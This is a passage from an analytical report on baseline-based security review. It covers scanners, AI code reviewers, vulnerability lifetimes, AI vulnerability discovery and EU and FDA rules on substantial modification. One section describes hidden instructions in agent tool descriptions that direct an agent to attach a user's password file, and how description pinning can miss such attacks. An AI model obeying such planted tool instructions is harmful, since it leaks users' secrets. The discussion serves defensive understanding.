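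It's hard to know how many flaws escape this way. Trail of Bits, a security company, advises users to check for Semgrep's paid version because its cross-file tracking catches about 250% more true positives. That figure compares two editions of the product, and the difference between a full scan and a pull-request scan in the paid edition may be smaller.

smtan's *SAST GitLab Advanced SAST Diff-based Scanning* (2025), a design document from the code host GitLab, proposes a different shortcut. It would scan the changed files and the files that depend on them, but not the files that they import, because a change affects only files that rely on it. Adding `search.py` does not alter what `forms.py` does, so the scan would leave out `forms.py`, even though the visitor's text enters there.

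The document gives an example of a flaw that a quicker scan can miss. File A imports B, B imports C, and C imports D. Untrusted text enters in C and does harm in A. If a developer changes C, a scan that covers two levels of dependent files finds the flaw because it includes both C and A. If the developer changes D, the scan misses the flaw because it covers only D, C and B. smtan acknowledges the problem and proposes keeping GitLab's security approval rules as they are, while warning users that these quicker scans can miss flaws.

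GitHub's scanner should do better on the invoice example if it can follow the text between files. It shows an alert on the line that triggers it, here the new database query, and lets the reviewer trace the text back to its source.

A change can also make an old line dangerous. Suppose `search.py` has existed for years and was safe because `invoice_note` returned text that the company had written itself. A pull request then changes that function to return text from a visitor, which makes the old query in `search.py` dangerous. Until March 2023, GitHub showed every alert that was unique to the pull request's branch, so the author would have seen this one. Since then, according to GitHub's *Code scanning shows more accurate and relevant alerts on pull requests* (2023), pull requests show only alerts inside the changed lines, and the full list is on a separate security page. This probably removed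 many irrelevant alerts, as GitHub intended, but it can also leave out alerts that the pull request caused on lines it didn't change.

SonarQube users have met the same problem from the other side. Javier, in *Date of creation of an issue*, asked about a serious issue that the tool had attributed to a colleague who had left the company almost two years earlier. Javier found no changes to the affected code in at least 18 months. A reply in the thread suggested how this can happen. If someone updates a method so that it can return nothing at all, every old piece of code that uses the method needs an extra check. The issue is new, but it appears on lines whose author may have left long ago. (The reply offered this as a possibility and did not establish that it was the cause.)

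### New rules and tainted baselines

Switching on a new detection rule can also produce findings in code that no one has edited for years. Before version 6.3, SonarQube presented these as new, and developers, including SonarSource's own, had to silence them or edit code they had no plans to touch. Version 6.3 instead gave such issues the date on which someone last changed the line, so that teams could activate new rules "with abandon", according to the announcement quoted in the forum thread *In a short living branch*.

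This is fair to the person whose pull request comes next. But a team often adds a rule because people have just learned that a common pattern is dangerous, and that is when it should check its old code. SonarSource's sandbox is a partial solution. It holds issues that arise from updating SonarQube itself, leaves them out of the pass conditions, and can open them automatically after a set number of days.

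SonarSource dates issues the same way when they arise on untouched lines because of a different compiler, framework or dependency (code from elsewhere that a project relies on). The reasoning is weaker here, because if upgrading a dependency makes an old line dangerous, the upgrade caused the problem, just as Ariane 5's new flight path did. SonarSource still leaves the issue out of "new code".

After a new rule is added, a scanner that examines both the old and the new commit with the current rules will find an old flaw in both and correctly label it as old. A scanner that relies on a stored file of earlier findings will label the same flaw as new, because the earlier rules did not detect it and the file has no entry for it. The team can regenerate the file, but any findings that really are new will then be recorded as old too.

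Correct matching doesn't help if the baseline contains a serious problem that nobody reviewed. Suppose an attacker planted a hidden login in a company's software a month before the company bought a scanner. The first scan may well detect it. But if the team stores all 2,000 findings as its baseline without reading them, every later scan will label the hidden login "unchanged", and OASIS suggests that tracking software might do nothing with unchanged findings. The team can't reasonably be expected to read all 2,000, because it wanted a baseline to avoid that work, but it can reduce the danger by reading at least the most serious ones before it saves the file.

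### The case for reporting only new findings

There is good evidence that developers respond to findings about their own changes. Facebook's engineers ignored almost everything in a nightly list of bugs, but fixed over 70% of what the same analysis reported during code review. No later evaluation described here repeats that comparison, though some recent figures are consistent with it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that at OpenAI, where an AI reviewer examines every pull request, developers change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

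The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the tools look for different things and OpenAI did not try delivering the same comments as a list of old bugs. Its figure shows that developers act on many comments they receive during review, but not that they do so because of the timing. OpenAI's data also suggest that developers still act on comments when AI wrote the code. On pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, 46% of the reviewer's comments led to a change, compared with 53% on those written by people.

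Even if the timing explains the difference at Facebook, it only justifies not interrupting the author with old findings. Most of the designs above keep a full list for someone else to read, but that list is easy to ignore because it doesn't block anything.

### What AI reviewers are told about old bugs

AI reviewers can read code more flexibly than scanners that follow fixed rules, and they don't need fingerprints to judge whether a change caused a problem. Their developers still have to tell them how to use that judgment. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* (2025) includes a prompt for its Codex models with the instruction "Flag only actionable issues introduced by the pull request." The model must also judge whether the patch is correct, which it can be even if the code next to it has a bug that destroys customers' data.

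Review tools differ in whether and how they report old flaws. The security-review command that Anthropic published in 2025 for its coding agent, Claude Code, told the model to consider only security problems that the pull request added, and not to comment on existing ones. Anthropic's separate Code Review product does report old bugs, under the label "Pre-existing". Sashiko, the Linux reviewer, mentions them in the same text as everything else, which can add several paragraphs.

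OpenAI has explained how it decides what is worth reporting. Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to choose findings that maximise this quantity:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a model is 90% sure it has found a bug that would create 100 hours of work for the company. Checking takes an hour, and a false alarm wastes another two. The expected benefit of reporting the bug is 0.9 × 100 − 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 88.8 hours. The formula doesn't include who caused the bug. By this calculation, the old TrueNAS bug that wiped encryption keys would be well worth reporting, but the instruction to flag only new issues excludes it.

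The saving is real only if someone fixes the bug, and a pull request's author may be the wrong person to ask for the fix. But the published prompt has no instruction to report the bug to anyone else either. A team can change the prompt or add its own guidance.

The prompt also leaves the model to decide whether a pull request "introduces" a risk that comes from the change interacting with existing code. If a developer adds a payment tool to an agent that already reads unfiltered web pages, one model might report the risk because the tool makes fraud possible, while another might attribute it to the web reader and leave it out. A clearer instruction would be to report any risk that the change creates or increases, including through existing flaws.

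To follow that instruction, the model would need to see more than the diff. Trębacz and colleagues note that most earlier AI reviewers saw only the diff and perhaps a little surrounding code, so they were fast but often missed how a change interacted with the rest of the system. When the team gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. A reviewer with that access could open `forms.py` and see that the text comes from a visitor. OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* still describes the product as reviewing the diff, with a focus on serious issues.

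OpenAI accepts that its reviewer will miss some real bugs, because people stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety. With the published prompt, a clean review means at most that the model found no serious new problems.

### Trusting a tool's first description

Baselining has an equivalent for the tools that agents use. A tool server is a program that offers tools to agents, with a written description of each, such as "adds two numbers" or "sends an email". The model reads these descriptions to decide which tool to use, so whoever writes a description can hide instructions in it. The server's owner can also change a description after a user has approved the tool. For example, the owner could add an instruction to a previously harmless description, telling the agent to attach the user's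 password file to every email.

Some scanners guard against such a switch by pinning the description. When the user first approves a tool, the scanner computes a hash of the description, a short code that in practice changes if any letter does. It recomputes the hash later and warns the user if it has changed. The security company Invariant Labs included this feature in MCP-Scan, its 2025 scanner for tool servers.

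Comparing hashes avoids the matching errors that Li and Yang measured, because any edit changes the hash. But this means that correcting a spelling mistake triggers the same warning as adding a malicious instruction. Users who receive many harmless warnings may begin to approve them without reading them.

More importantly, a hash doesn't show whether the text is safe. If the user approved a description that already told the agent to attach the password file, the scanner will not warn about a change unless the owner later edits the description, for example to remove that instruction.

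How well pinning protects users therefore depends on the check that comes before it. MCP-Scan also searches descriptions for hidden instructions, which protects users from those it can recognise. When its makers improve that search, users need to run it again on tools they have already approved, because pinning flags only descriptions that have changed.

A tool can also change while its description stays the same. The owner of a server can keep the description "sends an email" but alter the program to send a copy to someone else. To detect that, a user would have to pin the tool's code as well as its description, which is often impossible when the tool runs on another company's computers.

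## Do flaws left in the baseline get fixed?

A team that records a baseline usually plans to stop adding flaws first and fix the old ones later. It is hard to establish how often teams fix the old ones, because most research on how long flaws last covers flaws that went unnoticed for years, whereas the flaws in a baseline have already been reported by a scanner. That research is still relevant, since the code behind any baseline also contains flaws that no tool has detected yet.

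### How long flaws last

OpenBSD is an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter traced the origins of 140 vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) reported in it between May 1998 and November 2005. Of these, 87 (62%) were already in the first version they studied. Code from that version still made up at least 61% of the system at the end of the study period, and more in earlier years, so the old code accounted for about its share of the vulnerabilities or slightly less.

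It took at least 2.6 years for people to report half of those 87 old vulnerabilities. Reports fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, and the only one that fitted the data implied that people had found 67.6% of the old vulnerabilities. By that estimate, about 40 remained after seven and a half years of work by a security-minded team.

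In the earlier paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people keep finding vulnerabilities in a piece of software at a constant rate. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. They concluded that both become more secure with time.

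All such counts depend on how hard people look for flaws. Ozment and Schechter had no data on the number or skill of the people searching, so some of the fall from 58 to 28 could reflect less searching. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), Clark, Frei and colleagues examined a decade of vulnerabilities and found that factors outside the software affected the rate of discovery much more than the software's quality did.

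The largest of these lifetime studies, *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022), covers 5,914 entries for 11 open-source projects in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. It estimated the time from the change that introduced each flaw to the change that fixed it. It tested this method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins other people had already traced. The estimates were too high by 117 days on average, with a standard deviation of 932 days, so the method works for large groups but not for single flaws.

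The average lifetime was 1,501 days, or about 4.1 years. It ranged from about two years in Chromium, the code behind Google's browser, to nearly nine in the network tool tcpdump. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, in which the share of flaws that last longer than t years is

S(t) = e^(−t/4.1)

Half of the flaws are gone after about 2.9 years, half of the rest after another 2.9, and so on. The average age of the flaws people fixed also rose by about 43 days per year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think programmers were probably adding flaws at least as fast as they fixed them. If programmers had been adding fewer flaws and catching up with the old ones, the average age could also have risen, but the shape of the distribution should have changed, and it didn't. One hopeful sign they found is that vulnerabilities were younger on average than the code around them.

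These lifetimes are probably underestimates, because the data include only flaws that someone has found. The same applies to *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, which reports that half of the 3,663 vulnerabilities it covers, all with public patches, stayed unfixed for over a year.

### The argument for leaving old code alone

Google's Android team makes the best case for tolerating old code. For decades, most serious vulnerabilities in large systems came from memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. Languages such as C and C++ allow these errors, while newer ones such as Rust prevent most of them. Google (2024) argues that a company doesn't need to start by rewriting its old C++ code. If programmers write new code in safe languages and leave the old code mostly untouched except for bug fixes, the number of vulnerabilities should fall anyway,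 because those in the old code "decay exponentially".

Google puts the average vulnerability lifetime in Android and Chromium at about 2.5 years. By the formula above, new code should then have e^(5/2.5), or 7.4, times as many vulnerabilities per line as five-year-old code. With the 4.1 years that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured, the factor is 3.4. Rewriting the old code first would target the code with the fewest flaws per line.

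Android's record fits the prediction. Memory-safety errors fell from 76% of its vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, although most of the code was still in unsafe languages. In 2025 the share dropped below 20% for the first time (Vander Stoep, 2025, *Rust in Android*). The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, to an estimated 36 for 2024, so the share did not fall merely because other vulnerabilities increased.

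Vander Stoep also reports one near miss in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. The Rust code is younger, so people have had less time to find its flaws, but that can hardly explain so large a difference.

Android's figures are strong evidence for writing new code in safer languages, but weaker evidence that old code becomes safe, since Google also ran other programmes to secure its unsafe code during these years. *Android’s November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) describes a more recent and very large monthly release, but testing the decay argument would require knowing when each flaw entered the code.

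The word "decay" is also slightly misleading, because vulnerabilities disappear when somebody finds and fixes them or happens to rewrite the code, not on their own. A team has already found any flaw it puts in a baseline, so if no one is going to fix that flaw, its age offers no reassurance.

### Old bugs in heavily reviewed code

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release, partly because the model was so good at finding vulnerabilities. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave the model a program's source code, asked it in effect to find a vulnerability, and left it to experiment. Many of the vulnerabilities it found were ten or twenty years old.

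The oldest bug was in OpenBSD, in a feature its developers added in 1998, the year Ozment and Schechter's data begin. An attacker could use it to crash any OpenBSD machine that answered over TCP, the standard protocol for internet connections. Both long studies of OpenBSD concluded that its security was improving, and they may well be right, but this bug was there almost the whole time. A thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

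Another flaw was in FFmpeg, a video-processing program that researchers have tested for years by feeding it millions of random files. FFmpeg divides each frame into slices and records in a table which slice each part of the picture belongs to, using the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". Ordinary video has a handful of slices per frame, but an attacker can construct a frame with 65,536, so that one slice gets the number 65,535. The program then treats an empty position as part of the picture and writes outside its memory.

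That choice of number dates from 2003 and was harmless until programmers reorganised the code in 2010. The resulting flaw is therefore a real case of interaction risk, and it went unnoticed for 16 years. Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

A few very old flaws are consistent with the decay argument, because an exponential distribution has a long tail. With an average lifetime of 4.1 years, about 2% of flaws should last more than 16 years and about 0.14% more than 27. Among 5,000 flaws, about 100 would last more than 16 years and about 7 more than 27. These numbers are rough, because the formula fits less well beyond about 14 years. To find out whether the old code was worse than expected from the formula, someone would have to publish the ages of all the flaws the model found, including the recent ones.

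The examples do weaken the inference from a flaw-free record to safety. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all files of some type start with a serious flaw, and that years of testing would find 80% of such flaws. If testers have found nothing in a particular file, the chance that it has a flaw falls from 50% to about 17%:

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 0.17

Some flaws are so subtle that the same testing would find only 5% of them. If that testing finds nothing, the chance that the file has such a flaw falls from 50% to only about 49%, however old the file is. A file's age is useful evidence only if the file has been searched a lot, and only about the flaws that kind of searching could find. This limit mattered less when subtle flaws were expensive to find, because most attackers couldn't find them either. Once a search costs a few thousand dollars, a team has little reason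 to rely on a file's age instead of searching the file.

Easier searching should also speed up the process described in the Android argument, because people would find flaws sooner and the flaws would disappear sooner, provided someone fixed them.

### Finding has become easier than fixing

Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. *Project Glasswing* (2026), its May update, reports 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in those projects, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these severe ones. They confirmed 90.6% as real and 62.4% as both real and severe.

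Repairs came much more slowly. By then Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 severe vulnerabilities to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic noted that most maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for a fix, and that it had probably missed some patches. But several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

The same imbalance remained in early November. The figures below cover vulnerabilities of every severity that Anthropic had disclosed to maintainers. The May figures are from Anthropic's public dashboard, as preserved in a message on a security mailing list run by Openwall (2026), and the November figures are from Anthropic (2026).

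| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
| Vulnerabilities disclosed | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched vulnerabilities doubled, but the number waiting for a patch tripled. They were all in code that already existed when Anthropic examined it, so a review of the projects' next changes would treat them as inherited.

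*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gives a harsher assessment. It reports that Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings in November and marked only 217 as fixed. Since September, the ledger had gained almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. It also listed 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn.

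VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities and Anthropic sells models that find them, so both have a commercial interest. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), published on a German site, compares their figures and concludes that VulnCheck's criticism is partly right and partly a misreading of the data. One problem with dividing 217 by 37,966 is that maintainers can't fix flaws nobody has told them about, and VulnCheck had earlier noted that Anthropic had reported under 10% of its findings. KIberblick adds that outsiders can see only the open-source part of the programme. Companies such as Microsoft may be fixing flaws in their own products without announcing it.

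In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a June response to the May figures, the security expert Schneier (2026) found the low number of patches "weird" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. The ledger has since partly addressed that objection, but the patch rate is still low.

Maintainers also have to work out which reports are worth acting on. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, describes Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which sends bug reports, unchecked by humans, to projects that ask for them. VulnCheck found that the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had decided that 19 of the 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. A maintainer who ignores a backlog of such reports isn't necessarily being careless.

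Waiting has become riskier, however, because other people can find the same flaws. According to VulnCheck, maintainers had already patched 18 of the vulnerabilities in Anthropic's ledger before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck found that another company, AISLE, had discovered a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. If two defenders can find the same flaw independently, an attacker probably can too.

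AI seems to have made it much easier to clear a backlog when one organisation both owns the code and pays for the repairs. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 in three weeks, with a model already on general sale. Anthropic attributes the difference from open source largely to these companies fixing their own code. Anthropic has since reported fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). These totals don't include the number of flaws that remain, so they show that large backlogs can shrink quickly but not how much of any backlog is gone.

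### How people get used to a known flaw

Known flaws, like the bugs in Facebook's nightly list, often remain without anyone deciding to keep them. Once a flaw is in a scanner's baseline, it no longer blocks any change, and there is often no deadline for fixing it. Outside researchers who report a vulnerability usually wait 90 days before publishing it, which puts some pressure on the maintainer to fix it, but nobody outside the team is waiting for fixes to the flaws in its baseline file.

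After a year without incident, the team may also come to believe that the flaw is harmless. That year is weak evidence, because attacks may have gone unnoticed and cheap AI searching for flaws is too new for the past to be much of a guide to the next few years. The same limits apply to VulnCheck's count, which seems to support the team's belief because it identified only two vulnerabilities that attackers had used among the 442 catalogued ones that credit Anthropic.

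The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and called it the normalization of deviance. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, after hot gas escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had first found heat damage to an O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, although the design did not allow for any. They analysed the damage and concluded that the safety margin was sufficient, and the shuttle kept flying.

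More damage followed on later flights, and each time the shuttle came back. In 1985 NASA managers formally restricted launches because of the seals, then waived the restriction for every flight. The evening before the last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged the advice, and the company's managers withdrew it.

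Vaughan argued that most of the people involved had followed procedure, contrary to the common explanation that managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule. In her account, they had accepted a little damage to the seal as normal and judged the next case from there, so the damage became part of what this report calls the baseline.

Twenty-four successful flights were also much weaker evidence than they may have seemed. Even if every flight had been alike, a run of 24 successes would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a chance of disaster as high as 12% per flight:

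1 − 0.05^(1/24) = 0.117

And the flights were not alike, because none of the earlier launches had been as cold.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who demonstrates attacks on AI products, applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025). Companies know that prompt injection has no complete solution, and some warn about it in their documentation. Rehberger argues that they still let agents act on untrusted text with less and less human supervision because it usually works, and that they mistake the absence of a successful attack for security.

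Rehberger argues from examples and did not measure how companies' tolerance of risk changes over time. Vaughan's account has much better evidence, from interviews and NASA's own records, but it concerns one organisation and one type of seal. The figures on vulnerability lifetimes and patches are measurements, but they concern ordinary software and don't show why a flaw stayed, for example whether a maintainer had no spare time or a manager had stopped worrying.

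The agents' case also differs from Challenger in ways that make it worse. NASA's engineers could examine the O-rings after a flight and see how much had burned away. An agent that reads web pages for a year without meeting a malicious one shows no comparable damage, so its owner learns little about how it would respond to an attack. And unlike cold weather, an attack is deliberate, and an attacker who learns that an agent can spend money has a reason to look for its flaws.

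## How large must a change be before the law requires a new assessment?

A flaw in an approved product can stay there until somebody has to assess the product again, which the law usually requires when a change is large enough. The European Union (EU) and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judge size mainly by how a change affects a product's safety or purpose, so one altered setting can matter more than months of retraining. California, which regulates the most powerful AI models directly, leaves much of that judgment to their developers.

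### The European test

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on high-risk AI systems. High-risk systems include many in regulated products such as medical devices, and those used for certain purposes in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight.

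These requirements start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission’s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. No regulator has therefore enforced the rules described here. (Article 111 of the Act has separate exemptions for systems already on the market.)

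Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains when a change counts as a "substantial modification" under Article 3(23). It must meet all of these conditions:

1. It comes after the system has gone on the market or into service.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
3. It either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose that the assessment covered.

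Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, and recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats the modified system as a new one. If someone other than the provider makes the change, that person becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(b) and takes on the provider's duties. Article 25(1)(c) has the same effect on anyone who gives an ordinary AI system a high-risk purpose. A company that builds a tool for ranking CVs on top of a general chatbot would be an example, even if it never alters the chatbot. (For changes to general-purpose models themselves, the European Commission uses a different threshold, based on computing power.)

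Schnurr's main example is a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's personnel department starts using the system to judge employees for promotion as well, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. The vendor's assessment covered none of these changes, so they are likely to count as a substantial modification. The retailer would then have to take on the duties of a provider.

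Under the AI Act, the baseline for judging a change is the initial assessment, whereas some security scanners use the latest version. An unplanned change doesn't become part of the Act's baseline merely because people have used the system for a while.

The AI Act's test for a "substantial modification" comes from older EU law on product safety. Under the Commission's Blue Guide, which explains that law, a change is substantial if it creates a new kind of hazard or raises the level of risk. The AI Act's word "affects" is broader, and Schnurr describes the definition as neutral about whether a change is for better or worse. Read literally, it could cover unplanned retraining that makes a hiring tool fairer, which would give providers a reason to delay the improvement.

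The Blue Guide also reduces the work of a new assessment, because the provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect. This is sensible, but even a full new assessment can then rely on old results. If the first assessment missed a flaw in an unchanged part, the second may miss it too.

### Why planned changes are exempt

Some AI systems keep learning from their users after release. If every resulting change required a new assessment, nobody could lawfully run such a system for long. Article 43(4) therefore exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance, assessed at the start and recorded in the technical documentation.

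In effect, the first assessment covers a range of versions rather than one. Suppose a provider plans to retrain its hiring tool every month and to release a new version only if its error rates for men and for women stay below stated limits. The exemption applies to a version within those limits because the first assessment already considered changes of that size. It does not apply to a version outside them, which could bring risks that nobody has assessed.

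Schnurr points out that this gives providers a strategic choice. A broad initial assessment takes more work, but fewer later changes then need a new one.

It is less clear how specific the plan has to be. A provider could write that it "may update the model from time to time", and so foresee nearly every change without assessing any of them. That shouldn't be enough, since even planned changes have to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. But providers have little official guidance on how detailed those limits must be.

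### What the European test leaves open

The draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). When Schnurr wrote in June, the Commission had not yet published its guidelines on substantial modification.

Several ordinary changes to the retailer's system show why providers want them. In each case the system still ranks outside applicants:

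- The retailer uses it for every job it advertises instead of only entry-level ones.
- The personnel department retrains it on the past year's applications, which slightly shifts its performance across demographic groups.
- The department changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using a settings page that the vendor supplied.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one, which significantly changes the system's accuracy.

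Schnurr does not classify any of these as clearly substantial or clearly routine. The new cut-off involves no new code or data, but it could affect who gets an interview more than the retraining does.

Schnurr proposes that the guidelines list examples of changes that do and do not require a new assessment, and that they cover changes to instructions, filters and human oversight as well as to the model. The guidelines could also borrow a method from draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Under that guidance, a company asks whether an update opens new ways to attack the product, or changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk.

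Schnurr would generally keep routine updates outside the test so that providers are not afraid to improve their systems. Companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from that reading, supported or gave input to CERRE's project, although they bear no responsibility for the paper. The argument is reasonable if "routine" describes an update's effects as well as the provider's intentions. The two can differ, as they did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

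A harder problem arises when systems depend on each other. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and a second to monitor them afterwards. The second system's alarm threshold is based on the first system's scores. The provider of the first system recalibrates it on a larger group of patients, as its change plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But the scores now have a slightly different meaning, so the second system may perform worse although it hasn't changed. This is interaction risk, and it's possible that neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

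General-purpose assistants usually have no initial conformity assessment that fixes their purpose, so there is no baseline to compare a new use with. If personnel staff start asking an office chatbot to summarise CVs, and later to compare candidates, it is unclear at what point their employer has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose.

### Approving changes to medical devices in advance

The FDA has a more detailed system for planned changes. A manufacturer must generally make a new marketing submission before a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the manufacturer can avoid some of these submissions by including a predetermined change control plan when it first applies. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.

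The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), from August 2025. According to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a plan has these parts:

- A description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make, whether they will happen automatically, and whether they will apply to every device or only to some hospitals or patients.
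- A modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the results that each change must achieve and the conditions for going back to the previous version.
- An impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

If a change is in the plan and the manufacturer follows the protocol exactly, it only has to document the change. The device must keep its intended use. The guidance illustrates the limits with invented devices, including these two:

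| Device | Possible under its plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Software that detects when an intensive-care patient is becoming unstable | Retraining to reduce false alarms | A claim that it can predict instability before it starts |
| Software that analyses photographs of skin lesions for doctors | Use on more smartphones with good enough cameras | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |

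The December 2024 version of the guidance gives more detail on the first example. The manufacturer has to show that false alarms have fallen significantly and that the software still detects instability about as often as before, within a margin fixed in advance. This is the non-inferiority rule, the most demanding of the release rules for updates discussed earlier. The manufacturer also compares each update with the original device, so small losses of sensitivity cannot add up to more than the margin over successive updates.

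Retraining can give a model an unexpected ability. In the example, the new model's sensitivity and false alarm rate are unchanged, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict trouble. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new submission before it can advertise this ability.

A manufacturer whose retrained model misses the plan's targets generally needs a new submission to lower them, because that changes the plan. Releasing the model without meeting the targets would deviate from the plan, which would generally make the device illegal to sell across state lines. These consequences come from legislation, not from the guidance, which is not binding.

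The FDA's approach leaves much less room than the European exemption for a vague promise to update the model, because each planned change must have its own test. It also depends heavily on the first review. If a manufacturer later applies for a different change, the FDA does not intend to re-examine whether updates made under the plan were adequate. A mistake in the plan's tests could therefore affect every version released under it.

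Few devices had such plans at first. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found them in the public summaries of 28 (16.7%) of the 168 devices the FDA authorised in 2024. The FDA published its final guidance only in December 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to how common the plans have become since.

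### Devices that resemble earlier devices

The first review of a device is often itself a comparison. Under the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer can get a device cleared by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, an earlier device legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The review is essentially an incremental test of one product against another, although the FDA can also ask for evidence of the new device's performance.

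*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 668 of the 691 AI devices on the FDA's list from 1995 to 2023 took this route. The public summaries described the study type for 368 of the 691 devices, and only six of those studies were randomised clinical trials. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of software that analyses the heart's arteries, concludes that clearance certifies equivalence to a predicate but not clinical benefit.

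A predicate may have its own predicate, forming a chain. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter et al., 2023) traced these chains for AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of the devices originated from a device without AI. The AI's task also changed often along the chain, especially in radiology.

For example, one program might measure spots on a scan. A second might highlight suspicious spots and gain clearance by comparison with the first, and a third might rank patients by urgency and gain clearance by comparison with the second. A doctor who relies on the third program needs to know whether it ranks patients correctly, and the first program's record provides no evidence of that, even if each step looks reasonable.

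Muehlematter and colleagues regarded the changing tasks as a safety concern, but reported that only a few recalls might have involved the AI components. This is mildly reassuring, but recalls are more likely to reveal a device that breaks down than one that misses slightly more tumours than it should, because a doctor may never learn that the software was wrong.

More recent figures are similar. Among the 141 different predicates for devices cleared in 2024, Almarie and colleagues found 50 (35%) without machine learning. They identified machine learning from the FDA's list, so they would have counted any device missing from it as conventional. The predicates were fairly new, with a median of 2.2 years since clearance. But the study examined only the most recent link in most chains, and a chain of ten such links would go back about 22 years.

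If a predicate has a change plan, Congress requires a manufacturer to compare its new device with the predicate as the FDA originally authorised it, without any updates made under the plan. The updated predicate can serve as a baseline only after the FDA clears it in a later submission. Without this rule, a company could compare its product with a version that the FDA had never examined.

### California's "substantially modified" models

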